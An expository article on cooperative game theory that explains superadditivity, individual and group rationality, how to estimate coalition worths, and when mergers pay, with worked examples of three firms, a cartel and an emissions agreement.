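# Superadditivity, Individual Rationality and Group Rationality: When a Coalition of Agents Can Hold Together

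## The three conditions and the kind of game they describe

Cooperative game theory is the mathematical study of agents who can make binding agreements and share what they earn together. An agent, or player, is any decision-maker with its own payoff, such as a person, firm, state or computer program. A group of agents that acts together under a binding agreement is a coalition, and the coalition of all the agents is the grand coalition. *Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007) applies the theory to partners who split a profit, towns that share the cost of a water plant and parties in a parliament. *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013) adds robots and web services.

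Three conditions recur throughout this literature. Superadditivity means that when groups merge, they lose no value. Individual rationality means that no agent gets less than it could get alone. Group rationality means that the agents divide everything they earn together. Superadditivity concerns how much groups of agents can earn, while the other two conditions concern how the agents divide it, and much confusion comes from failing to separate these questions.

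### Agreements that bind

Game theorists usually date their subject from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Kalai points out that the book contained both a strategic theory, about the moves each player chooses, and a coalitional theory, about the groups players form and how they distribute payoffs. These developed into non-cooperative and cooperative game theory, respectively. The names are a little misleading, since the agents in a cooperative game can be entirely selfish and may end up not cooperating at all. The game is called cooperative because somebody, such as a court, can enforce the agreements the agents make.

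An example from Kalai shows the difference. A seller chooses high, medium or low quality for an item with a fixed price, and a buyer decides whether to buy it without knowing the choice. If the buyer buys, high quality gives the seller 0 and the buyer 3, medium quality gives them 3 and 2, and low quality gives them 4 and 0. Without a sale both get 0. In a single sale with no contract, the seller does best by supplying low quality to a buyer who buys, so the buyer gains nothing from the trade. An analysis of the separate moves then has to consider repeated sales, where a patient buyer can punish bad quality. The two could sustain a great many patterns of behavior there, and the analysis doesn't single one out. If they can sign an enforceable contract, the analysis is much shorter. Medium quality yields the highest total, 5, and the remaining question is how to split it.

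Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes a trade-off between modelling individual moves and using the cooperative model. A model of individual moves can show how the details of an interaction affect its outcome, but its predictions may be highly sensitive to those details. The cooperative model leaves the details out, so its conclusions do not depend on them. However, it mostly takes as given that a coalition has formed and what it can achieve, and does not explain how the members reached that point.

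### Worths, payoffs and money

The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff that S can guarantee its members, whatever the agents outside it do. The function v is called the characteristic function, and by convention the empty group has worth 0. With n agents there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, or seven for three agents and more than a million for twenty.

In this example, three firms, A, B and C, could run part of their business jointly. The worths below are yearly profits in millions of dollars. How to estimate them is a separate problem.

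| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 100 |

AB is short for the coalition {A, B}, and ABC is the grand coalition, generally written N. A payoff vector lists what each agent receives, here x = (x_A, x_B, x_C), and x(S) is the total that the members of coalition S receive.

A single number per coalition is an adequate description only if the members can divide that number however they like. This assumption, called transferable utility, means that agents can transfer payoff to one another one for one, like money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, adopted it openly as a simplification, treating money as every participant's aim. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, separate it into two assumptions. The first is that the rules permit side payments.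 The second is that each agent's utility is u(a) + m, where a is the outcome and m is the money the agent receives or pays, so an extra dollar adds the same amount of utility whatever the outcome and however rich the agent is. They regard this form of utility as a fair approximation when the transfers are small relative to the agents' incomes.

Their voting example shows how much depends on side payments. Three voters choose between two options by majority. One option is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3, and the other is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the rest. The grand coalition is worth 20. If the voters may pay one another, they can choose the first option and divide the 20 as 5, 5 and 10. If the rules forbid paying for votes, only two payoff vectors are possible, (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15), and 20 is a very poor measure of what the group can do. Firms that count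 their profits in dollars and can write contracts with each other come much closer to meeting the assumption that payoffs can be transferred, which is why the other example uses firms.

Transfers also help hold a coalition together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagine a profitable partnership in which the rules give most of the gain to one partner, while the other could get more for itself from a less profitable venture elsewhere. It is then in the favored partner's interest to give up part of its gain to stop the other from leaving. An agent's share in a coalition therefore depends partly on the other coalitions its members could have formed.

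### The conditions on the three firms

A game is superadditive when any two coalitions with no member in common are worth at least as much merged as apart:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Aumann, in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961), describes superadditivity as the condition that whatever two coalitions with no members in common can achieve separately, they can also achieve together. The three firms allow six comparisons. A and B earn 30 apart and 50 together, A and C earn 40 and 50, and B and C earn 50 and 80. When the third firm joins an existing pair, the total rises from 80 to 100 if the newcomer is C, from 70 to 100 if it is B, and from 90 to 100 if it is A. The total rises in all six cases, so the game is superadditive.

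Kaneko and Wooders include superadditivity in the definition of a game, while Gilles and van den Brink (2025), in *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games*, treat it as a property that only some games have. Someone who doesn't yet know whether a merger is worthwhile needs the second convention, because assuming superadditivity would settle that question in advance.

Individual rationality is a condition on a payoff vector. Each agent must receive at least what it could get alone:

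x_i ≥ v({i}) for every agent i.

For the firms, this means at least 10 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. Lindahl (2017) explains in *Cooperative Games* that a selfish agent offered less does better alone and has no incentive to join.

Group rationality, in Aumann's definition, holds when no other feasible payoff vector gives more to every agent. (Some authors, Airiau among them, use the name for a stronger condition on every subgroup.) With transferable utility it reduces to one equation, which many texts call efficiency:

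x(N) = v(N).

Group rationality reduces to the requirement that the payoffs add up to v(N). Suppose the firms plan to take 15, 30 and 40, a total of 85 out of a possible 100. Splitting the remaining 15 equally would give them 20, 35 and 45, so every firm would gain and the original plan was not group rational. The same method improves any vector whose total falls short of v(N). If the total already equals v(N), a vector that gave every agent more would add up to more than v(N), which the agents cannot pay out. This assumes that the agents cannot beat v(N) by splitting into smaller groups, which is true in any superadditive game.

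Here are four ways to divide the proceeds of the same three firms:

| Payoffs to A, B, C | Total | Individually rational | Group rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 35, 45 | 100 | yes | yes |
| 5, 45, 50 | 100 | no: A could get 10 alone | yes |
| 15, 30, 40 | 85 | yes | no: 15 goes unshared |
| 5, 30, 50 | 85 | no: A could get 10 alone | no: 15 goes unshared |

The game is superadditive in every row because superadditivity depends only on the seven worths, which never change. An analyst can check it before anyone proposes a division. Whether cooperation among A, B and C is individually rational also depends on the payoffs, so it cannot be checked until someone proposes them. A merger that creates a lot of value can therefore still come with terms that A should refuse, and the remedy is to change the terms and keep the merger. If the merger itself destroyed value, better terms could not restore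 it.

The table also shows that individual and group rationality are independent of each other. Group rationality alone gives a single agent very little protection. Gilles and van den Brink note that a division of the full proceeds can contain negative payoffs. For the firms, the vector (−20, 60, 60) is group rational, although A would pay 20 to take part.

### When an acceptable division exists

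A payoff vector that is both individually and group rational is an imputation. It is natural to ask when there is one at all, and the answer is simple. An imputation exists exactly when the grand coalition is worth at least as much as its members are worth separately:

v(N) ≥ the sum of v({i}) over all agents i.

In an imputation, each agent gets at least its stand-alone worth and the payoffs sum to v(N), so v(N) must be at least the sum of the stand-alone worths. Conversely, when v(N) is at least that sum, Lindahl constructs an imputation by giving every agent except one its stand-alone worth and giving the remaining agent whatever is left. The inequality guarantees that this remainder is at least that agent's own stand-alone worth.

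The firms' stand-alone values sum to 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 and the grand coalition is worth 100, so imputations exist, with a surplus of 40 to bargain over. Lindahl's construction, with A taking the remainder, gives (50, 20, 30). Giving the surplus to B yields (10, 60, 30), and giving it to C yields (10, 20, 70). The imputations are these three vectors and all their weighted averages, which form a triangle when plotted.

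Superadditivity guarantees that the inequality holds. When the agents join one at a time, each merged coalition is worth at least the sum of its parts, as in 10 + 20 ≤ 50 and 50 + 30 ≤ 100. The inequality can also hold in a game that is not superadditive. Lindahl gives a game with three players in which player 1 alone is worth 0, players 2 and 3 are worth 2 each, every pair is worth 3, and all three together are worth 5. The game is not superadditive because players 2 and 3 earn 4 apart but only 3 as a pair. The stand-alone worths still add up to 4, which is less than 5, and the vector (1, 2, 2) is an imputation.

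The same thing happens if the worth of BC in the firms' example drops from 80 to 40. B and C would then do better apart, so superadditivity fails, but the set of imputations doesn't change. That set depends on only four of the seven worths, those of the single firms and the grand coalition. With twenty agents, it depends on 21 of more than a million worths. The conditions coincide only when there are two agents, because the only possible merger then is the grand coalition.

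Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, rank imputations as the middle of three levels of stability. They sit above divisions that merely share out the full proceeds and below the core, the set of divisions that no group of agents could improve on by leaving. The imputation (50, 20, 30) is not in the core, because B and C receive 50 between them and could earn 80 without A.

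Someone deciding whether a set of agents should cooperate first assigns a value to each coalition and tests whether merging coalitions increases their total value. If it does not, they look for a better way to group the agents. They then check what each agent could get elsewhere, whether the proposed division distributes all the proceeds, and whether any smaller group would gain by leaving. Finally, they set individual rewards so that agents who pursue their own payoff also serve the shared objective.

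## Working out what each coalition is worth

The three-firm example gave the worths in a table, but in practice the analyst has to work them out, and all three conditions depend on the result. The grand coalition is the easiest to value because it has no outsiders, so v(N) is the highest total that all the agents can produce together. A smaller coalition's payoff usually depends on what the remaining agents do, so the analyst has to make an assumption about their behavior.

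### What a coalition can guarantee

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the worst. They treated the situation as a contest between S and all the other agents, who act together to keep S's total as low as possible. In the notation of Kaneko and Wooders, the rule is a max-min:

v(S) = max min (total payoff of the members of S),

where S picks a joint strategy to maximize the total and the outsiders pick one to minimize it. To apply the rule, list the joint strategies open to S, find the lowest total to which the outsiders could push S under each one, and take the highest of these. In Kalai's example of the seller and the buyer, the buyer can hold the seller to 0 by not buying, and the seller can hold the buyer to 0 by supplying low quality. Each is therefore worth 0 alone, while the pair is worth 5.

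A coalition's worth can depend on who commits first. Suppose A and B plan a joint plant in either the north or the south, and C is also about to choose a region. A and B will earn 60 if C chooses the other region and 40 if C chooses the same one. If A and B have to commit first, a hostile C follows them and they earn 40. If C has to commit first, they avoid C and earn 60. If A and B choose by a coin toss that C can't see, they expect to earn 50 whatever C does, which is the worth of AB in the three-firm table.

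Aumann defined effectiveness separately for each order of commitment. A coalition S is alpha-effective for a payoff vector if it can choose in advance a single joint strategy that gives every member at least its entry in the vector, whatever the outsiders do. It is beta-effective if, for every joint strategy of the outsiders, S has a reply that gives every member at least that much, so the outsiders cannot stop S from getting it. Without the coin, A and B have an alpha worth of 40 and a beta worth of 60.

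With the coin, both worths are 50. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the order of commitment doesn't matter when two sides have exactly opposed interests and both can randomize. The theorem applies to a coalition that pools its payoffs into one total and faces outsiders who want to reduce that total. So if payoffs are transferable and the agents can randomize, alpha and beta give the same v.

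They can differ when members cannot pay one another. In one of Aumann's examples, players 1 and 2 jointly choose a row and player 3 chooses a column. The cells give the payoffs to players 1 and 2.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 each want at least 0. If they know that player 3 plays column 1 with probability q, they can play row 2 with probability q, and both expect exactly 0. If they have to fix their mixture in advance, they can't guarantee 0 each, because any chance of row 1 gives player 2 a negative expected payoff against column 1, and playing row 2 for certain gives player 1 a negative payoff against column 2. The pair is therefore beta-effective for (0, 0) but not alpha-effective. If player 1 could compensate player 2, the pair would be alpha-effective too, because their payoffs add up to 0 in every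 cell.

Aumann found a reason to prefer beta when agents meet repeatedly, although alpha looks like the more natural reading of "guarantee". A coalition that breaks an arrangement in one round may face retaliation in later rounds, so it gains only if it can keep its advantage. Aumann showed that when the game repeats forever, the payoff vectors that no coalition can upset by changing its strategy are exactly those that no coalition can improve on in the beta sense. The resulting game is always superadditive under either definition, as the next section explains.

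### Outsiders with interests of their own

The trouble with the max-min rule is that it assumes outsiders will do whatever hurts S most, even if they badly hurt themselves too. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, hurting S is the same as helping oneself. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, points out that more than 400 of the 740 pages of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* concern zero-sum games. Most business and politics is not zero-sum, so outsiders who hurt S may also hurt themselves.

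Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that the outsiders' desire to harm S was "by no means obvious" in a general game, but defended the rule, arguing that outsiders can extract compensation by threatening harm. They added that the real justification would have to come from success in applications. Ray finds the defense weak because such a threat makes sense only in a model of continuing relations, which is a different game. Ray keeps the rule for cases where outsiders have no effect on S, so that every assumption about their behavior gives S the same worth. Examples are towns that each pay for their own local services and traders who exchange only what they already own.

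The rule can work badly in other settings, such as a cartel. Suppose three identical firms sell the same product. In Ray's model, each independent seller earns D/(m + 1)² when there are m sellers, where D depends on demand and costs. Set D at 144. If the three firms act as one seller, they earn 36 in total, or 12 each. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the firm that left earns 16 and the pair shares 16. If all three compete, each earns 9. But the other two firms could flood the market and drive the price down to cost, so the guaranteed worth of a single firm is 0. An analyst who used that number would predict that a firm accepts any share of the 36, although it could earn at least 9 by leaving.

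A cautiously low estimate of a coalition's worth makes it easier for others to exploit that coalition. If v({i}) is too low, proposals that agent i would reject pass the individual rationality test. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, makes the same criticism of the alpha and beta worths in a market with two sellers, where they allow any division of the joint profit that gives neither seller less than zero.

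### Outsiders who split up and outsiders who stay together

*The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1994), which studies pollution that crosses borders, calls the behavior of outsiders "a major unsolved problem" in the theory of economies with many producers of a public good. To address it, the paper assumes that when S forms, its members choose the joint action that is best for S, and each outsider separately chooses what is best for itself. The gamma worth of S is its total payoff in the resulting Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party can gain by changing only its own action.

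Chander proves that alpha worth ≤ beta worth ≤ gamma worth for every coalition S. The beta worth is what S gets from its best reply to the most damaging actions the outsiders could take. The gamma worth is what S gets in an equilibrium where it also makes its best reply, but to actions the outsiders chose for their own benefit. Those actions can't hurt S more than the most damaging ones, so the gamma worth is at least as large as the beta worth.

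The opposite assumption is that the outsiders stay together as one coalition. Chander attributes it to the economist Eric Maskin, but Hart and Kurz (1983) had already modelled both responses in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*. In their gamma game, a coalition breaks up completely when a member withdraws, and in their delta game the remaining members stay together. The two assumptions give S very different values when cooperation among the outsiders benefits it. In the cartel, a firm that leaves is worth 9 if the other two split up and 16 if they don't. Its share of the joint profit is 12, so it gains by leaving only if the other two stay together.

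### The emissions example

In Ray's model of pollution control, the assumption about outsiders decides whether an agreement is possible. In an example with four identical countries, each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country, wherever it happens. A country that abates q units pays q²/2, so its payoff is Q − q²/2 when total abatement is Q.

A country acting alone gains 1 from an extra unit and pays q for it at the margin, so it stops at q = 1. A coalition of k countries counts the gain to all its members, which is k per unit, and has each of them abate until q = k. The coalition as a whole then abates k² units, and each member pays k²/2. What outsiders abate adds to everybody's payoff, but it doesn't change the best choice of any coalition. With four countries there are five possible arrangements, and these are the results:

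| Arrangement | Total abatement | Payoff per country | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 4 | 3.5 | 14 |
| One pair, two alone | 6 | 4 in the pair, 5.5 alone | 19 |
| Two pairs | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Three together, one alone | 10 | 5.5 in the three, 9.5 alone | 26 |
| All together | 16 | 8 | 32 |

Full cooperation produces the highest total payoff by a wide margin, and an equal split gives each country 8. Whether a country should accept 8 depends on what it could get by refusing. A country acting alone would abate 1 unit, at a cost of 0.5. If the other three abated nothing, it would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is its guaranteed worth. If they acted separately, total abatement would be 4 and it would get 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If they stayed together, they would abate 9 units between them and it would get 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

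The same calculation for coalitions of every size gives three different characteristic functions:

| Size of coalition | Others abate nothing | Others act separately | Others stay together | Its total at 8 per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 24 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

If the others abate nothing or act separately, 8 per country is more than any smaller group could earn per country. If the others stay together, each country could earn 9.5 on its own. Giving all four countries that much would take 38, but they have only 32 to share, so no division satisfies all of them. The countries, their costs and the benefits of abatement are the same in every column.

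If one country leaves, the other three get 16.5 by staying together. If they abated nothing to punish the leaver, they would get only 3, all of it from the one unit that the leaver abates. They would lose 13.5 to take 9 from the leaver, so this threat is hard to believe. Splitting up would give them 10.5, and they and the leaver would each lose 6. That hurts the three countries less than abating nothing, but still leaves them worse off than staying together.

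Chander defends the threat to split up. In a model with three players, negotiations resume in every period until some coalition forms. If one player leaves, the other two refuse to cooperate without it, provided the gamma worths allow a division that every group would accept. They expect the third to return, and full cooperation would give them more than a partial agreement. By the same logic, the countries here might turn down 5.5 each today in the hope of 8 each later. Chander contrasts this with Maskin's model, in which players can commit to staying out and the free rider benefits most.

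The disagreement comes down to how easily an agent can reverse its exit. Ray gives the example of a country that builds factories without pollution controls and can't afford to rebuild them. Its exit is permanent, so the others may as well cooperate with one another. If the country can add the controls later as modules, leaving is only a move in the negotiation. The others might then split up to bring the country back, or they might offer it a larger share to return. In the example, its return would raise the sum from 26 to 32, leaving 6 to bargain over on top of the 9.5 it already has. The prospect of such an offer makes leaving even more attractive.

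When exits cannot be reversed, Ray works out the outsiders' response instead of assuming it. After one of the four countries leaves, each of the other three gets 5.5 by staying. A second country would also get 5.5 by leaving if it expected the last two to stick together. Ray first assumes that this tie is settled in favor of the larger group, then reaches the same outcome in a formal bargaining model without that assumption. In that outcome, one country stays out, three cooperate, and the four together lose 6.

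With five countries, full cooperation holds. If one left, the remaining four would face the problem just described and split into one country alone and a group of three. The first country to leave would then get 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gets when all five cooperate. Full cooperation fails again with six or seven countries and returns with eight. Neither a rule that outsiders always split up nor a rule that they always stay together would produce this pattern.

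### A worth for every partition

If a coalition's payoff depends on how everybody else has organized, the direct solution is to record its worth in every case. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, proposed a theory based on partitions, which are divisions of all the agents into separate coalitions. A partition function gives each coalition a worth within each partition that contains it. In the emissions example, a lone country's worth is 3.5 if the others are all separate, 5.5 if two of them form a pair, and 9.5 if they all join together.

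To give each coalition a single value again, the analyst has to guess how the outsiders will group themselves. According to Montero (2022), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, the guesses in the literature are usually extreme. A pessimistic coalition expects the grouping that is worst for it and an optimistic one expects the best, whatever the outsiders would prefer. For the lone country, these guesses give values of 3.5 and 9.5. The pessimistic value is well above the guaranteed 0.5 because the outsiders, however they group themselves, still abate as much as suits them.

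A partition function also records how a coalition affects the agents it leaves out, which a single v(S) does not. In one of Montero's examples, three agents get 3 each on their own. Any two that merge get 7 between them, one more than they got separately, but the third drops to 0. All three together get 8. Every merger of two coalitions increases the combined payoff of the agents who merge, but the agents as a group do best, with 9, if nobody merges. Someone deciding on behalf of all the agents should count the losses to outsiders, but an adviser to the two who merge has no such reason unless the outsider can retaliate.

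This extra detail increases the number of worths to compute. Three agents need 10 instead of 7, four need 37 instead of 15, and ten need 562,595 instead of 1,023. Modellers can still manage small cases. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) describes simulations in which Eyckmans and Finus divided the world into six regions and computed the equilibrium for each of the 203 possible partitions.

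Before taking on that work, it helps to check whether outsiders affect what a coalition is worth. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues list the usual causes for software agents in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*. Groups get in each other's way when they draw on the same limited resource or have conflicting goals, and they help each other when their goals partly overlap. For the three firms, the questions are whether they sell to the same customers, compete for the same workers or suppliers, or benefit from each other's research. If the answers are all no, one number per coalition is enough.

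### Costs and units

The worth of a coalition should be what its members have left after subtracting the costs of cooperating. Sandholm and colleagues mention communication and coordination costs, possible antitrust penalties, and the harder planning problem that a merged group faces. With limited time or computing power, the group may not find the best plan, so Sandholm and colleagues allow v(S) to stand for the best result that S can reach with the computation available to it.

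If running all three firms jointly would bring in 112 a year, and joint management and legal work would cost 12, the right entry for ABC is 100. If an analyst enters 112 and remembers the 12 only after the firms have agreed on their shares, those shares will add up to more than the firms will have. Entering 100 and then deducting the costs again from each firm's share counts them twice. One-off costs, such as merging two computer systems, have to be spread over the years that benefit from them if the other entries are yearly profits. Payments from one member to another cancel out, so they do not belong in v.

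A coalition's worth also has to be in units that agents can add up and transfer to one another, such as dollars of profit. Ranks and satisfaction ratings do not work, because the sum of two agents' ratings is meaningless and agents cannot transfer rating points to each other. A later section covers the same problem with test scores for teams of AI agents.

Benefits that are not in money can sometimes be converted to it. Kaneko and Wooders use the amount that an agent would pay to move from the present situation to the new one. If B would pay 3 million dollars for the reputation it gains from working with C, then 3 million goes into the worth of BC. If the results are uncertain, the agents also have to be neutral toward risk, so that an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth the same to them as a certain 10. A firm close to bankruptcy is not neutral toward risk, and an average profit overstates what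 a risky venture is worth to it. If the benefits can't be expressed in a common unit, v(S) has to be the set of all payoff vectors that S can achieve for its members, as in Aumann's treatment.

Even with good units, adding the same amount to every coalition's worth can change which mergers seem worthwhile. Sandholm and colleagues do this to remove negative numbers and describe the new game as strategically equivalent to the old one, but in general it isn't. If 30 is added to all seven worths of the three firms, A and B are worth 40 + 50 = 90 apart but only 80 together. Their merger used to gain 20 and now seems to lose 10, because A and B each receive the extra 30 when separate but share a single 30 when merged. The safe method is to choose a fixed amount for each agent and add it to the worth of every coalition that the agent belongs to.

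### Estimating worths from limited evidence

With twenty agents there are 1,048,575 coalitions to value. Sandholm and colleagues prove that if even one coalition is left unexamined, its worth could be so large that any grouping of the agents chosen without it is arbitrarily far from the best. An analyst who wants to skip coalitions therefore has to know something about how the worths are determined.

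Structure of this kind is often available. If the agents are identical, only the size of a coalition matters, so twenty agents need only twenty numbers. If output depends on the members' abilities through a formula, as in one of Ray's examples, it is enough to estimate each agent's ability and the formula. Kaneko and Wooders describe markets in which only pairs of one buyer and one seller create value. The worth of a larger group is then the highest total it can reach by pairing off its members. With ten buyers and ten sellers, the worth of every coalition can be calculated from 100 numbers for pairs and 20 for single agents. All these shortcuts are assumptions, which can be tested by measuring a few larger coalitions directly and comparing the results with the calculated worths.

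Measured worths are also noisy. Suppose each entry in the three-firm table is an independent estimate with a standard error of 5. Merging A and C seems to gain 50 − 10 − 30 = 10, but this figure combines three estimates, so its standard error is about 8.7 and the gain could easily be due to chance. The gain of 30 from merging B and C is much less likely to be due to chance. Averaging three estimates of every worth would reduce the standard error of each gain to 5, which makes the case for merging A and C reasonable but not strong. Extra measurements are most useful for close comparisons like this one.

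Choosing the coalition with the highest of many noisy estimates adds another bias. The errors in that estimate tend to be favorable, so the coalition's true worth is probably lower. The bias grows as the analyst compares more coalitions. Measuring the chosen coalition again and using only the new measurements removes it.

Any payoff is also measured under a particular partition of the agents into coalitions. If an economist observes a country outside a climate agreement while three others cooperate, the measured payoff will be near 9.5. That is accurate for a free rider, but it is a poor estimate of what the country would get if its departure caused the agreement to collapse. The record should include what the other agents were doing at the time.

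### Signs that v is wrong

Some errors in these estimates show up before anyone acts. If a coalition's estimated worth changes when outsiders regroup, one number per coalition is not enough. A quick test is to estimate the same coalition's worth under two different groupings of the outsiders. If two groups seem to earn less together than apart, the analyst should be able to name the cost responsible, such as coordination or a legal penalty. Without such a cost, the merged group could do whatever its parts did separately, so the low figure probably means that nobody has found its best plan yet or that the estimate is wrong.

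Other errors show up as predictions of behavior that no sensible agent would choose. If the worths are too low, the model predicts that agents will accept terrible terms, like the cartel member who settles for nothing, and if they are too high, the agents' claims add up to more than there is to share. Claims that total 38 when there is only 32 to share may correctly explain why a treaty fails, but if the four countries have kept a treaty going for years, the first number to doubt is the 9.5 assigned to each country. The others might not stay together after one country leaves, or leaving might hurt a country in a way that the model omits.

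Agents' behavior is also evidence about v. If an agent leaves an arrangement that, according to v, gives it more than any alternative, its alternatives may be worth more than v({i}), or the payoff may omit something the agent cares about. If agents stay when leaving would be profitable according to v, the analyst may have overlooked a cost of leaving or misjudged how the others would respond. Agents also make mistakes, so neither observation proves that v is wrong, but repeated surprises in the same direction usually indicate which assumption needs changing.

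## Testing whether merging pays: superadditivity

Once every coalition has a worth, an analyst can test whether merging coalitions gains or loses value. If agents can transfer payoff to one another, the analyst checks the inequality from the first section, v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T), for every pair of coalitions with no member in common. If any pair fails, the game is not superadditive.

Comparing totals can mislead when agents can't pay one another. Suppose A earns 10 alone and B earns 20 alone, and a joint venture would pay 5 to A and 45 to B. The total rises from 30 to 50, but A loses 5 and B has no way to compensate it. For such cases Aumann defined v(S) as a set instead of a number. The set contains every payoff vector in which the members of S can obtain their own entries by acting together, whatever the other entries are. The condition becomes

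v(S ∪ T) ⊇ v(S) ∩ v(T).

A vector in the intersection gives the members of S something S can achieve and the members of T something T can achieve. The merged coalition must be able to achieve the whole vector. In the example, (10, 20) is in the intersection. If the venture is the only thing A and B can do together, the pair can't reach (10, 20) and the condition fails. If they can also keep running their own businesses after merging, the condition holds.

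With transfers, the two versions agree. A coalition S can pay its members any amounts that total at most v(S). The payments that S and T could make separately therefore total at most v(S) + v(T), and the merged coalition can make all of them exactly when v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

### The case for assuming it

In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), Aumann and Dreze call superadditivity "intuitively rather compelling". The usual reason is that two groups that merge can keep doing what they did before, so together they should earn at least as much as they did separately. Sandholm and colleagues describe this as the classical argument that almost all games are superadditive.

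The argument is a proof for guaranteed worths, where v(S) is the highest total that S can secure whatever everybody else does. Let S and T be two coalitions with no member in common, and R the remaining agents.

1. S has a joint strategy that earns its members at least v(S), whatever T and R do.
2. T has a joint strategy that earns its members at least v(T), whatever S and R do.
3. If S and T merge and each part plays its own strategy, the members of S still earn at least v(S), because step 1 covers everything T and R might do. By the same reasoning, the members of T earn at least v(T).
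4. The merged coalition can therefore secure v(S) + v(T). Its worth is the highest total it can secure, so v(S ∪ T) is at least v(S) + v(T).

The same steps prove Aumann's condition for alpha-effectiveness, with each member's payoff in place of the totals. Beta-effectiveness only requires that S have a suitable reply to each thing the outsiders might do. Its proof is harder because S and T must each know the other's choice before replying. Aumann holds R's strategy fixed and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that S and T have a pair of strategies that are suitable replies to each other.

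The proof doesn't carry over to every other way of valuing coalitions. In the emissions example, the four countries are identical, so there are four kinds of merger to check. The game is superadditive if the outsiders abate nothing, and also if they act separately. If the outsiders stay together, a single country is worth 9.5 but a pair is worth only 12, less than the 19 we get by adding two single countries' values. Two countries can't both earn 9.5 on their own, because each country's 9.5 assumes that the other is cooperating with the remaining two. Adding v(S) to v(T) makes sense only if the two coalitions can earn those amounts at the same time. In their course slides *Coalitional Game Theory*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham justify superadditivity when coalitions can work without interfering with one another.

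Outsiders may also change their behavior in response to a merger. According to *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024), members who can form a coalition at no outside cost can repeat their earlier strategies, which guarantees them their earlier total as long as the other players' coalitions stay the same. That condition is not quite enough in the cartel from the previous section. Three separate sellers earn 9 each, but if two merge, their combined earnings fall from 18 to 16, even though the third firm is alone both before and after.

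Suppose the price falls by one dollar for each extra unit sold, and each of the three separate firms sells 3 units at a profit of 3 dollars per unit. After two of them merge, the pair would like to sell less than its old total of 6 units to push up the price. The third firm expects this and raises its sales from 3 units to 4, and the pair's best reply is to sell 4 units at a profit of 4 dollars per unit. The pair then earns 16 dollars, 2 less than the two firms earned before merging. If it could publicly commit itself to selling 6 units, the third firm would stay at 3 and the pair would still earn 18 dollars.

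### What merging commits the members to

Most objections to assuming superadditivity concern whether the members can merge and still carry on as before. Two firms that sign a cooperation agreement and change nothing else lose only the legal fees, but many mergers do not let the members continue as they were.

Superadditivity can fail when agents must communicate to cooperate. Saad, Han and colleagues (2009), in *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks*, describe receivers that pool their signals and decode them jointly. If the channels between the receivers are free of noise, sharing signals uses up none of the gain and the game is superadditive. In many other network problems, devices must first negotiate or exchange information, which uses up part of the gain, and a coalition of all the devices is seldom the best arrangement.

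A merged group also has a harder planning problem. Suppose two delivery companies each have one truck and ten stops. Each company can order its stops in about 3.6 million ways. If they pool their work, there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways to divide the twenty stops between the two trucks and order them. Sandholm and Lesser (1997), in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, study agents that pay for computation and so weigh the quality of a plan against the cost of finding it. They tested their theory on vehicle routing with real data from five dispatch centers and found that the cost of computation affects which coalitions are best.

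Harder planning alone is not a sufficient objection, since the merged company could keep each truck on its old route. The difficulty matters when the members lose that fallback, for example because they promised customers joint deliveries or spent the available time on the joint problem before discovering that they couldn't solve it.

The law can remove the fallback too. If antitrust law forbids a coalition, Aumann and Dreze suggest giving it a worth of minus infinity. Other rules permit a merger but reduce what the merged group can receive. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) proves superadditivity for agents that can pool their resources fully, then considers per-recipient limits, such as caps on public funding, radio spectrum or airport slots. If two research institutes can each receive 30 in grants and a merged institute can also receive only 30, the merger has to create 30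 of value elsewhere to break even.

A merger can make an old plan unaffordable for some members. *A Cooperative Game Theoretic Model for Sustainable, Smallholder Carbon Farming* (2026) proves superadditivity by letting every farmer keep the same plan after a merger, which requires that every farmer can afford the coalition's average cost per hectare. Suppose one group has 100 hectares at a cost of 10 per hectare, another has 100 hectares at 20, and together they would pay 13. Merging cuts the total cost from 3,000 to 2,600. The farmers who paid 20 are better off, but a farmer in the cheaper group whose plan is affordable only up to 12 per hectare has to give it up. If members could transfer money freely, the 400 saved would easily cover the gap.

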